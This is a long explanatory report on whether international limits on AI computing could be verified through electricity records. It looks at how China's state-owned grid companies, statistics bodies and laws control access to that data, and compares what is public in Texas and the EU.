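# Verifying AI limits through electricity data when the state controls the grid

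## What is power-based verification, and what does it need from the state being checked?

Power-based verification means using evidence about electricity supply or use to check whether a country keeps to limits on AI computing. Such limits might cap the size of a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) or the number of chips at one site. The method relies on the large amount of electricity that training uses. Developers train the largest systems by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. The chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. Even a government that keeps the software secret and the building unmarked has to get the power from somewhere, and the people who run power plants, lines and meters routinely keep records.

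The host state is the country whose compliance is being checked and where the power system is located. The verifier is the foreign government or international body that does the checking. In many countries, the state owns the grid company that reads the meters and runs the office that publishes the statistics, so the evidence is held by the same state that is being checked.

No international agreement to limit AI computing exists yet, but in September 2026 the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The texts are nearly identical, except that the White House now writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes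 "AI". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes any means of verification, and treats them as confidence-building measures, not arms control.

The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. *US-China Verification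 of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how far the two countries could cooperate on checking each other's AI commitments.

### Power, energy and chips

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. The relevant units for AI are the kilowatt (kW, a thousand watts), the megawatt (MW, a million) and the gigawatt (GW, a billion). A customer's or site's load is the power it draws. Energy is the total electricity used over a period. A site that draws 1 MW for one hour uses 1 megawatt-hour (MWh). National statistics usually give energy in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a million MWh.

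The Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a yardstick, shows how chip counts translate into power. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 watts. Adding its share of the power used by the surrounding server and the building's cooling brings the figure to roughly 1.3 kW, so 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Some published estimates are lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses 10 MW for 10,000, or 1 kW each. Estimates for 100,000 H100s therefore range from 100 to 130 MW. Since sites hold chips of many makes, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100.

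A year's energy use is the power draw multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh a year, and the 130 MW site uses about 1.14 TWh.

Mixing up the two quantities can lead a search astray. Consider a training run of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), the size above which the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on a model's developer. An H100 can perform about 10^15 such steps a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice:

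- 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours
- 6.9 million chip-hours × 1.3 kW ≈ 9,000 MWh

A site drawing 130 MW uses those 9,000 MWh in under three days, while a site drawing 4.2 MW takes three months. A verifier who looks only for big loads will miss the slower run, and one who has only annual totals cannot tell the two apart because both use the same energy.

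### From the generator to the national statistic

Suppose the 130 MW site exists and a verifier wants to find it in the records. The first records come from power plants. A plant's operator meters the output at the generator and again where the plant joins the grid, because the plant uses some of its own power for pumps and fans. The grid operator, which runs the transmission network and balances supply and demand, receives readings from large plants every few seconds. These readings show how much electricity entered the system and when, but not who used it. If the site has a captive power plant, one that supplies its owner directly, the electricity may never pass the meter at the grid connection.

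High-voltage lines then carry the power across the country, and the grid operator measures voltage and current at the ends of each line. It needs accurate readings because supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and false readings could lead it to overload a line or black out a region. These are therefore probably the most reliable numbers in the whole chain when the operator records them, though it could later show outsiders different ones. They measure flows between places, so a verifier who had them could see that a district was taking in 130 MW more than last year, but would still have to find out why.

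At a substation, transformers step the voltage down, and the grid company meters the power passing through. A 130 MW customer often has its own substation, so the reading is close to the load of that one site. A 10 MW customer is more likely to share a substation with an industrial park or part of a town, so the reading combines its load with theirs.

The utility's meter at the edge of the customer's property is the best single instrument for power-based verification. For large customers, it typically records electricity use every fifteen minutes to an hour. But it measures everything on the property together, including chips, cooling and lighting, so a data center inside a steelworks is counted as part of the steelworks. Generators on the customer's side of the meter lower the reading by the amount they supply.

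The utility's billing department then turns the readings into monthly figures for energy use and peak demand, and attaches a name, an address and a tariff category. Anyone searching for a hidden site needs these labels as much as the numbers, but the labels are entered by a person, not measured. No instrument on the line can show whether a customer listed as an aluminium smelter actually makes aluminium.

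Finally, a statistics office or energy ministry adds up the figures reported by utilities and large firms and publishes totals by sector, region and month or year. Most outsiders see only these totals, which are nearly useless for finding one building. In a country that uses 10,000 TWh a year, roughly China's scale, the site's 1.14 TWh is about one part in 9,000. Even a one-gigawatt site would account for less than 0.1% of the total.

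### Three questions for the same records

The data a verifier needs from this chain depends on what it wants to know. To find out whether an undeclared site exists, it needs records for every large electricity customer in the country, with accurate addresses and descriptions, because a single missing customer could be the undeclared site.

Checking whether a declared site is larger than its owner stated requires much less. The verifier knows where to look and needs one trustworthy measurement of all the electricity flowing in, including supply from any captive power plant. The load limits how much computing the site can be doing, so a site that never draws more than 20 MW is not running 100,000 H100s at full power. It doesn't show how many chips the owner has, since some may be idle. The same load also supports more computing as hardware improves. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that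 chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, 20 MW would support about four times as much computing after three years, so a verifier who doesn't know which chips are inside can badly misjudge the site's capacity even with a perfect meter.

The hardest thing to learn from electricity data is what the chips are doing, such as training a new model or answering users' requests with an existing one (inference). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. However, those classifiers also used other data, including network traffic and how busy the processors were, and they ran in cloud services whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. Scher and Thiergart expect disguise to require little sacrifice, since an operator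 might make training resemble inference by slowing it by 20 per cent, which any government could tolerate. They consider a combined method more promising, in which an inspector reads the code once while recording the chips' power draw, and afterwards checks only that the draw still matches that baseline. This requires access to the code and a trustworthy sensor close to the chips, neither of which grid records can provide.

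### What the proposals take for granted

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found power monitoring in five. The proposals differ on where the data would come from, and some barely address that question.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a verifier could get grid data by espionage or use devices to measure activity on the grid. They class both as national technical means, the methods a verifier can use without entering the host state or asking its permission. Espionage fits that definition, but a measuring device fits only if someone plants it secretly or it works from a distance. If the host state agrees to the device, its use is a form of inspection. Data stolen from a grid control room would be valuable because the operator needs true figures to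 keep the power supply running. But a verifier may be unable to show the data to anyone without exposing how it got them, and the host state can always call them forgeries.

Wasil and colleagues would then use a site's energy consumption to estimate how many FLOP it had performed. They call such measurements coarse and doubt that these would catch anything but large violations, and the 9,000 MWh calculation above shows why. If the operator switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, the H100's peak speed doubles and the energy per operation falls by about half. If the chips achieve 20 per cent of their peak speed instead of 40, the energy per operation doubles. An estimate from energy alone could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, even if nobody tries to deceive.

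One precedent cited for power-based verification is the work of economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. The precedent is awkward here because the comparison is evidence against the growth figures only if the energy figures are more reliable. A state that knew a verifier was using its electricity data to find data centers would have a reason to falsify that data too.

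Scher and Thiergart list "power grid analysis" alongside human sources and cyber operations as ways intelligence services might find undisclosed data centers. They do not want an agreement to depend on it and would rather track chips from the factory onward, mainly because of distributed training, in which several sites work on one model over ordinary long-distance links. A run that needs 100,000 H100s might be split across twenty sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, which they consider too small a footprint to help much in a search. For a threshold above 50,000 chips at one site, they think looking for data centers could work, though less robustly than tracking chips.

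Koopmanschap and Barten did the most to determine where power monitoring stops working. The pattern to look for is a high load that hardly changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings don't have this pattern, but plenty of other customers do. The utility can see a 10 MW load, but it blends in with those of smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. The US government's energy statisticians have identified 137 such mines in the United States alone. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's comparisons and ratings at four sizes.

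| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Steady load | Ordinary customers with similar loads | Rating if nobody hides the site | Rating if the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The largest cryptocurrency mines (up to 500 MW) | Works | Works in part |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large campuses | Works in part | Fails |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | Works in part | Fails |
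| 100 | 100 kW | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone | Fails | Fails |

These ratings are judgements, not test results, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that their treatment of active concealment is thin. They also say that the method requires the utility's cooperation, which limits its use against an adversary. Where the state owns the utility, the method in effect depends on the cooperation of the party being checked. Their paper does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, so even the more favourable ratings assume that someone has already obtained reliable records.

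Even with honest records, nobody knows how often the method would raise a false alarm. Ansari rates power monitoring as usable today for coarse detection, noting that sites already have meters, but found no published study that measures the false-positive rate of power-based training detection. On power alone, a training run looks like other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. The false-positive rate matters because hidden sites would be rare. If a country had 1,000 customers with flat loads above 10 MW, and five of them were secret data centers, a test that caught all five and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would produce about 55 suspects, 50 of them innocent. At a false-positive rate of 30 per cent, there would be about 300 suspects, and the list would be of little use unless satellite images or informants could shorten it.

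Rahman (2026) is much more confident, writing in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that frontier-scale data centers "cannot be hidden" because they use too much power and take up too much room, so grid monitoring and satellite imagery can track them. Satellites can observe a site without the host government's consent, but grid monitoring needs someone inside the power system to take readings, keep them, match them to the right customer and hand them over unaltered.

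In Rahman's paper, the evader is a developer and the searcher is a governing body, which could presumably get the data by ordering utilities under its authority to hand over their records. A company would have a hard time drawing 130 MW without its own government noticing. If the evader is the government, the load is just as large, but the people who can measure it work for the evader. The claim therefore establishes that someone in the host state will know about the site, but it gives a foreign verifier no way to find out what that person knows.

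### Omission, relabelling and withholding

A host state can deny a verifier accurate load data in three ways. It can omit from its records electricity that its plants generated or its customers used. It can relabel real electricity, counting it under a false customer, sector or purpose. It can also withhold the records altogether.

A data center's consumption is easiest to omit from the reported figures when its electricity never enters the public grid. Wasil and colleagues list placing a data center inside a power plant among the ways to evade energy monitoring. A 10 MW hall inside a 2,000 MW station would take half a per cent of its output, which the operator could pass off as the station's own consumption or leave out of the reported generation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a relatively straightforward way to hide at any scale, and they add that policies encouraging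 data centers to bring their own power supply may make such arrangements look normal. Scher and Thiergart point to naval reactors, of which the United States has at least a hundred, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think that a state could set up hundreds of megawatts covertly, though with some difficulty. Hiding a site that draws on the public grid requires more falsification, because officials must remove its consumption from the accounts and then either remove the matching generation or pass the difference off as losses.

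Relabelling spares them that work, because every megawatt-hour stays in the books and the national total remains correct, with only the name on the account falsified. The 130 MW site appears in the records as an aluminium smelter, a customer that also runs at full power day and night, and its 1.14 TWh goes into the statistics for metals. No check on totals will find the change. The verifier would need evidence from outside the electricity records, such as pictures showing that the supposed smelter receives no ore and ships no metal. The overlap that Koopmanschap and Barten found at 10 MW helps the host state, because it gives the state many believable labels to choose from.

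If the host state withholds data instead of falsifying it, the verifier has no false entry to detect. The state can stop publishing a series, delay it, or refuse a request on grounds of security or commercial secrecy. The verifier can see the refusal, but it is weak evidence of cheating because governments with nothing to hide also guard detailed maps of their grids. The state can also keep publishing accurate national totals, in which one site is too small to notice, while withholding the substation and customer readings in which it would stand out.

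## Who holds the electricity records in a state-run grid?

China is the obvious case to examine because any agreement to limit AI computing would have to cover it, and the state owns almost every organisation that measures its electricity. China used 10,368 TWh in 2025, according to China Information News (2026), a newspaper supervised by the National Bureau of Statistics. Three grid companies deliver most of the country's electricity.

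### The three grid companies

State Grid Corporation of China is by far the country's largest grid company. According to its annual responsibility report, *社会责任报告 2025* (2026), its territory covers 26 provinces and province-level regions and has more than 1.1 billion people. The company sold 6,540 TWh in 2025, about 63 per cent of national consumption, and the load on its grids peaked at 1,235 GW. The report gives no current count of smart meters, which send their readings automatically, but by the early 2020s the company had installed roughly half a billion, enough for nearly every home and business it supplies.

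State Grid's annual report to bondholders, *国家电网有限公司公司债券年度报告（2025 年）* (2026), lists the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) as the company's sole shareholder. SASAC supervises the largest state companies for the State Council, China's cabinet. The report also describes the company as completely independent of SASAC in its business, staff, assets and finances. That may be true in company law, but the Communist Party has its own control over the company. Every general manager and deputy general manager who took up or left a post in 2025 also sat on the company's Party group, the committee through which the Party leads the firm. The chairman is the Party secretary, and the Party's central leadership decides who gets the top posts. The list of senior managers includes the head of the team that the Party's anti-corruption commission stations inside the company.

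China Southern Power Grid supplies about 270 million people in Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan. SASAC controls it too, but the provinces of Guangdong and Hainan and the state insurer China Life also hold shares. The third company, Inner Mongolia Power, serves western Inner Mongolia and belongs to the regional government, not SASAC. A State Grid subsidiary serves the east of the region.

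The two smaller companies matter more for AI than their size suggests. Inner Mongolia Power serves Hohhot and Ulanqab, where technology companies have built large data centers, and Southern Grid serves the Gui'an data center cluster in Guizhou. A verifier with full access to State Grid's records would still miss all three places.

### From one meter to the national total

Suppose the 130 MW site is in a State Grid province. Its meter sends load readings to a collection system run by State Grid's provincial subsidiary. The subsidiary's marketing department uses the readings to calculate the monthly bill and keeps the customer's file, which includes an industry code.

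The dispatchers who balance the grid have little need for that file. They rely on separate instruments at power plants and substations, which send readings to control rooms at local, provincial, regional and national level. State Grid's organisation chart includes the national dispatch center, so the company measures much of the same electricity twice, once to charge for it and once to keep the grid stable. An inspector with access to both sets of records could compare them, but both would come from the same company.

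From here on, the reading appears only as part of a total. In 2025 State Grid started a national platform that tracks electricity use by province and industry every day, with a fuller analysis each month. Grid companies also report to the China Electricity Council, an association of power companies. Two State Grid chairmen, Liu Zhenya and Xin Baoan, have headed it. The National Energy Administration, an agency under the country's planning ministry, then publishes the monthly national figures.

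The National Bureau of Statistics repeats the consumption total without measuring it. Its newspaper credited the Energy Administration when it printed the 10,368 TWh figure. Matching figures from the Energy Administration, the Electricity Council and the statistics bureau therefore don't independently confirm the total.

The bureau does collect generation figures. Hu (2026), the head of its energy statistics department, reported that larger industrial firms generated 2,400 TWh in the first quarter of 2026. Since 2012 these firms have filed their returns online directly with the bureau, which gives local officials less opportunity to change them. This is a separate reporting line, but the bureau has no meters at the plants and depends on what the operators enter. Most big plants belong to other state companies.

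The energy-saving authorities, which are outside the grid company, also hold a record. The Energy Conservation Law requires any organisation that uses more than 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year to file an annual report with them. At the standard conversion of 0.1229 kg of coal equivalent per kWh, that is 81 million kWh, or a constant load of about 9 MW, so a data center drawing 10 MW all year would have to file. However, the operator writes the report, probably using the grid company's bill.

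| Record holder | What it holds | Where its numbers come from | Is it an independent check on the meter reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Internal readings and annual energy report | Its own instruments and its bill | Partly, if it has its own meters |
| Grid company, marketing | Load readings, bill, name, industry code | The customer's meter | No, this is the original record |
| Grid company, dispatch | Flows through lines and substations | Separate instruments | Technically yes, but the same company runs both |
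| Power plant operator | Electricity generated and sent out | Meters at the plant | Separate company, usually state-owned, and it cannot see the customer |
| China Electricity Council | Industry totals | Returns from power companies | No |
| National Energy Administration | Monthly consumption by sector | Power companies' reports | No |
| National Bureau of Statistics | Generation by larger firms, plus the consumption total | Plant returns, plus the Energy Administration | Only for generation |

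### How many organisations does a false record need?

Relabelling the 130 MW site as a smelter could take only one dishonest party, the owner. If the owner lies when applying for a connection and the grid company doesn't check, the company can record the wrong industry code without anyone there knowing. If the grid company knowingly helps, two parties are involved. Officials at the Electricity Council and the Energy Administration then work in good faith with correct readings recorded under the wrong industry.

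Omitting the site requires changes to many more records. If the marketing department deletes the account, someone has to alter the substation record as well, and the dispatchers must keep the true readings for themselves and prepare a false set for outsiders. A generating company must also understate its output to the grid company and the statistics bureau, unless the grid company books the missing electricity as losses. If the site draws on plants in another province, a second provincial grid company is also involved. *我国建成全域贯通世界级供电服务网络* (Su and Wang, 2026) reports that 2,124 TWh crossed provincial borders in 2025, about a fifth of all consumption.

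For a large site on the public grid, the deception then involves the customer, one or two provincial grid companies, at least one generating company and probably someone at the Energy Administration who can explain away a mismatch. Four or five organisations is a reasonable minimum, leaving aside whether the national accounts would still balance.

The company's financial audit is unlikely to help. State Grid's regulated business had revenue of 3.56 trillion yuan in 2025, or roughly 0.54 yuan for each kWh sold. At that price the site's annual bill would be about 620 million yuan, less than 0.02 per cent of the company's revenue. Auditors look for errors large enough to mislead bondholders, so they have no reason to search for one that small.

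When a captive power plant has no line to the public grid, the same owner controls the figures for both generation and use. China may not need to build a new plant for this. David Fishman, an analyst of Chinese electricity, told Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, that the country has at least twice the generating capacity it needs and could run idle coal plants if AI demand outgrew renewables. That overstates the dependable margin, because 1,460 GW of the 3,040 GW of capacity in State Grid's territory was wind and solar. The remaining capacity exceeded the peak demand of 1,235 GW by about 28 per cent, or 345 GW, which is still far more than any plausible secret data center would need.

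Spreading the records across many organisations protects a verifier less than it would in a country where those organisations had different owners, because the central government can give orders to nearly all of them. It still means that more people have to know about a deception, and any of them might talk or make a mistake. In a relabelling, however, most of the people who handle the record believe it is true and have nothing to leak.

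### What Chinese law allows a foreign verifier to see

Three laws restrict a foreign verifier's access to the meter data. The Chinese government can still agree to share the data under these laws, but they make its permission necessary at almost every step. An employee or company that helped a verifier informally would therefore take a serious legal risk.

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A serious breach can cost a company up to 5 million yuan. It is unclear whether an inspectorate created by an AI agreement would count as a law-enforcement agency, but a grid company would surely ask its superiors before giving it data. The law also sets up grades of protected data. Companies generally need a government security review before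 they send one grade, "important data", abroad, and detailed load records for a regional grid could easily qualify.

The state secrets law covers economic matters as well as defence. A revision that took effect in May 2024 requires government bodies to guard against data that become secret when combined. Electricity records fit this description well. One factory's load curve is commercially sensitive at most, but the load curves and addresses of every large customer in a province would reveal where its industry is, including plants that supply the armed forces. A verifier looking for undeclared sites would be requesting this combined data.

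China's Statistics Law, amended in September 2024, bars officials from disclosing data that identify a single respondent and allows them to use such data only for statistical purposes. Even a helpful official at the statistics bureau therefore could not simply give a foreign inspector the data that a power plant had reported. Many countries have similar rules, because firms would otherwise be less willing to answer truthfully. Foreign organisations also need approval to conduct their own surveys in China.

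The 2024 amendment also made local leaders more clearly responsible for preventing falsified statistics and wrote the Party's leadership of statistical work into the law. The rules on falsification are meant to stop local officials and companies from misleading Beijing. They give a foreign government no way to challenge a number that Beijing itself has falsified.

An agreement would therefore have to specify which records must be released, which authority must release them and how quickly. China would probably also have to exempt the transfer from some of its domestic rules. Otherwise, officials could refuse a request for meter data and correctly say that Chinese law requires them to refuse.

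### How the state finds loads for itself

The Chinese government has already searched the country for hidden computing. In 2021 it set out to eliminate cryptocurrency mining, in which racks of specialised machines run calculations day and night to earn digital coins. A mine's electricity use looks much like a data center's, and many mines had called themselves data centers.

Electricity use was part of the reason for China's crackdown on crypto mining and part of how officials enforced it. According to Fortune's *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021), a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the authorities acted after concluding that server farms were helping to drive up demand for coal. Late that June, State Grid's headquarters told its provincial companies to "clean up and crack down" on mines using power from the national grid, according to CoinDesk (2021). In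 September, the planning ministry asked local officials to look into abnormal power use (Fortune, 2021). Government agencies and state companies combined these checks with a search for internet addresses linked to mining, according to The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021).

In Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, the search detected even small loads. According to Tom's Hardware's *China Discovered More Cryptocurrency Miners Stealing Electricity*, the miners used 260,000 kWh a day across some 4,500 internet addresses. That is an average of 11 MW in total, or about 2.4 kW per address. Fortune puts the total at 0.01 per cent of Jiangsu's electricity demand.

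Many of these miners were on state premises. About a fifth of the Jiangsu addresses led to public institutions. The Block's *China's Zhejiang busts GPU miners earning crypto in government agencies* (2021) reports that investigators in neighbouring Zhejiang inspected government and Party offices, state companies, universities and research institutes. The provincial government counted 183 operations using public resources. Meng Wei, a spokeswoman for the planning ministry, told reporters in November that Beijing would also check schools, hospitals and community centres that receive subsidised power. Fortune (2021) reports that violators would have to pay higher prices.

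It is unclear how much of this investigators could have done with power records alone. They found the scattered machines with the help of network data, which a foreign verifier is even less likely to receive. Nobody published how many mines the search missed or how many innocent customers it flagged. Some miners also survived by making deals with existing factories, as The Block describes. Their machines then ran behind a factory's meter and under its name. This relabelling worked at least some of the time, even though the miners were private people and the state had every record in the country.

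In several provinces, environmental officials have had separate meters fitted to factories' production lines and to the filters that clean their exhaust. If the line is drawing power and the filter isn't, the factory is probably polluting. During smog alerts, officials can also check whether the plants they ordered to close have stopped. The method works because officials already know what each machine does and have a meter on it, whereas the utility has only a single meter at the property line.

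The same resources could serve a verifier if the Chinese government wanted them to. If Beijing ordered it, the grid companies could probably list every customer above 10 MW and provide several years of load readings for each. A verifier could pick out the flat loads, compare their meter readings with the dispatchers' measurements at the nearest substation, and ask for the customers' annual energy reports and visits to any sites that still looked odd. Few governments could assemble such complete evidence about so large a country, because few have so much of it held by so few organizations. But the verifier would still depend on the host state for the list of customers.

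### What the central government may not see

Even Beijing has weaker data on the large factories that generate much of their own power. The grid company meters what they buy from the public grid, but the factories themselves report what they generate and use on site. National statistics count power plants of 6 MW and above, including factories' own, so the totals include this electricity, but the figures are less well checked.

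Government policy is creating more arrangements of this kind. Since 2025 China has promoted direct green-power connections, in which a wind or solar farm supplies a user over a dedicated line. An article published by the National Bureau of Statistics describes a solar project expected to generate more than 3 TWh a year, all of which could go directly to nearby alumina refineries. That averages over 340 MW, more than twice what the 130 MW site draws. At Chifeng, in Inner Mongolia, a plant making hydrogen and ammonia gets all its power through a direct connection. These projects are not secret, but a data center with a similar supply would now look far less unusual than it would have ten years ago.

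Local grids add to the problem because their customers' records start with the local operator. In parts of the southwest, companies owned by local governments run small networks that grew up around hydropower. In Xinjiang, the Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation with its own towns, farms and factories, has a separate grid at Shihezi. Military sites are another likely gap, since a civilian energy official probably could not demand a base's load curve.

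Local officials also have their own interests. Zhang (2026) writes in *电亮北疆 “绿”动未来* that State Grid's subsidiary in eastern Inner Mongolia carries out the decisions of both State Grid's Party group and the regional Party committee and government. The two usually want the same thing. According to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021), local officials expected the closures during the mining campaign to help them meet binding energy-use targets. They therefore had good reason to search hard.

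Xinjiang, by contrast, had a reason to keep its mines, because it produces more electricity than it can send elsewhere and a mine will buy the surplus. Reuters later found that mining had returned there despite the ban. A miner who gave only his surname, Wang, said he had started in the region late the previous year and that new projects were under construction. The grid companies must have been able to see at least some of these loads, so it seems likely that local officials tolerated them or that nobody passed the information upward.

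Beijing itself doesn't simply trust the numbers it receives. China Information News (2026) reported that in May 2026 the head of the statistics bureau took an inspection team to Guangdong, the country's most populous province, and said that violations of statistical rules persisted in some regions and fields. He didn't specifically mention electricity.

These gaps create two problems for a verifier. A province or a state company might run an undeclared data center without telling Beijing, and the central government could then certify in good faith that no such site existed. And if a verifier found a site that Beijing did know about, Beijing could blame the province. The 2021 campaign makes that excuse less convincing for a site of 100 MW or more on the public grid, since officials who could find 11 MW scattered across Jiangsu would presumably notice a load nine times as large at one address.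 The excuse remains fairly believable for a site with its own power plant.

### The official figures for data centers

China publishes a monthly figure for electricity use by "internet data services", which the National Energy Administration compiles from the power companies' records. China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026) gives the July 2026 figure as 9.9 TWh, up 40.1 per cent on a year earlier. ITHome's *我国前 10 月全社会用电量同比增长 3.7%，全国互联网等数据服务业用电增速超 40%* gives the January to October total as 89.2 TWh, up 40.8 per cent. etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026) reports national consumption of 8,944 TWh for the same ten months, so the sector's share was about 1 per cent. The sector's average load over those months works out at 12.2 GW.

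The category is narrower than its name suggests, because the industry code normally follows the customer's main business. A company that rents out servers belongs in it, but a bank's data center would normally count as finance, a university's as education, and a carmaker's as manufacturing. The growth rate implies that internet data services used about 63 TWh in the first ten months of 2025, whereas the International Energy Agency estimated that China's data centers used roughly 100 TWh in 2024. The narrow category probably explains part of this difference, and both numbers could be right if they cover different buildings.

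A verifier can also learn little about AI from the series, since it combines training with video streaming, web hosting and everything else the servers do. The series also depends entirely on how the grid companies label customers in their files. Over ten months the 130 MW site would use about 0.95 TWh, or 1 per cent of the category. If officials moved the site to the metals sector, the category's total would be 1 per cent lower, while its growth that year was 26 TWh, as much as 27 such sites would use.

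Local figures are more revealing. ITHome reports that data centers in the Gui'an area used 3.37 TWh from January to October, an average load of about 460 MW. A single 130 MW site would be more than a quarter of that total, so its omission would be hard to hide from anyone who could count the buildings and estimate what each one draws. But such figures appear when local officials want to advertise their computing industry. ITHome's report gives a total for Gui'an and a growth rate for Jiangsu, but neither comes with a breakdown by site, which a district hiding a data center would have good reason not to publish.

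## Would a competitive electricity market give a verifier better evidence?

In China, nearly every organisation that measures electricity answers to the same government. A liberalised market divides the work among separate bodies. Generators compete to sell power, a network company owns the wires and usually the meters, and a market operator balances the system and works out who owes what. Retailers bill the customers, and a regulator oversees the others. Most of the European Union and most of Texas work roughly like this.

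If the 130 MW site were in Texas, the network company would read its meter and send the readings to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid. ERCOT would use them to charge the site's retailer for wholesale power. If someone deleted the meter from the accounts, the generators would still expect payment, and ERCOT would have to spread the unexplained energy over all the other retailers. A generator that helped hide the site by understating its output would lose the income from the unreported power.

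Omitting the site from the electricity data in Texas would take about as many organisations as it would in China, but no common superior could order them all to lie. But retailers might attribute the missing 1.14 TWh a year to metering error, since it is only about a quarter of one per cent of what Texas uses. Relabelling the site as an aluminium smelter would not affect anyone's income, so a retailer would have no financial reason to check what it really does.

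### What anyone can look up

The most detailed public source in the United States is a form that power plants must file with the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics office. It covers each plant's output, the fuel it burned and, for larger plants, each fuel purchase by supplier. Coal plants also name the mine. EIA's instructions describe software that flags odd values, which the plant must correct or explain, and EIA reviews the explanations. According to EIA, an older version of the form kept fuel stocks and some private plants' fuel costs confidential. The form applies to plants of 1 MW or more, but a plant of any size is exempt if neither it nor the site it stands on has a grid connection.

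EIA also publishes hourly electricity demand for each area in which a single operator balances supply and demand. These data are more useful to a verifier when the area is small. Seattle's city utility operates one such area, with an average load of roughly 1,100 MW, so a new 130 MW load that never switched off would stand out there but would go unnoticed in Texas, where total load is much larger. EIA (2020) warns that the series does not separate homes from factories, leaves out demand that on-site generators serve directly, and is published before errors are corrected.

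Requests for new connections could reveal a large site before it opens. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) puts the requests that ERCOT is tracking at more than 438 GW, nearly 89 per cent of it from data centers. Most of this will probably never be built. The tracking site lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live* found only 3.9 GW in operation in March 2026. It describes ERCOT's slide decks as the only public record, and these give totals rather than figures for individual sites. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) explains that the operating figure adds up the highest load each site has ever reached, whenever that was, so it doesn't show current load. In much of the rest of the country, the local utility holds the requests, and outsiders learn the totals from its demand forecasts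 or investor presentations.

Two kinds of local proceedings, air permitting and utility rate cases, can identify a particular site. Installing large generators normally requires an air permit, and the application gives the generators' number, size and location. This includes data centers' backup diesel generators, so their permits can give a fair idea of a site's planned load. In a rate case, a utility asks its state regulator to approve its prices, and the process reveals demand forecasts and construction plans. Consumer groups and industrial customers can question the utility's witnesses, and they have a financial reason to look for exaggeration.

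European grid operators send their data to a shared website, the transparency platform run by their association, ENTSO-E. EU rules require them to publish the total load of each price zone, which is often a whole country, and the output of every generating unit of 100 MW or more. The EU also requires operators of data centers with computing equipment rated at 500 kW or more to report their energy use each year. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, expect the resulting dataset to help show how AI is changing electricity demand. Governments and the European Commission see the individual reports, but the public sees only national and EU totals. Data centers that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt from reporting.

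| Public record | Level of detail | Delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power plant returns | Each plant, by month, with fuel | About two months for plants in the monthly sample, up to a year or more for the rest | Plants with no grid connection |
| US hourly grid data | Demand and generation by balancing area | One hour for demand, one day for generation, one to two days for sub-regions | No customers, no on-site supply |
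| Texas connection requests | State totals by stage of approval | About a month | No individual sites |
| US air permits | Each generator's size and location | Available before construction, if the owner applies | No record of actual electricity use |
| US rate cases | Utility costs, forecasts and some contracts | Irregular, often years apart | Key terms often blacked out |
| ENTSO-E platform | Load by zone, output of each large generating unit | One hour for load, five days for units | No customers |
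| EU data-center reports | National totals | Due by 15 May for the previous calendar year | No individual sites, defence exempt |

The two-month figure comes from a statement by EIA (2014) about its monthly data and is still consistent with the current filing deadline, the end of the following month.

### What stays private

None of these sources gives the electricity use of a named customer, which a verifier would most need to find an undeclared site. Utilities and retailers keep it confidential because a competitor could use a factory's load to estimate its production. Supply contracts between utilities and data centers usually stay secret too, or regulators release them with the price and quantity removed. Military bases do not publish their loads, and US regulators restrict access to detailed grid data that could help someone plan an attack.

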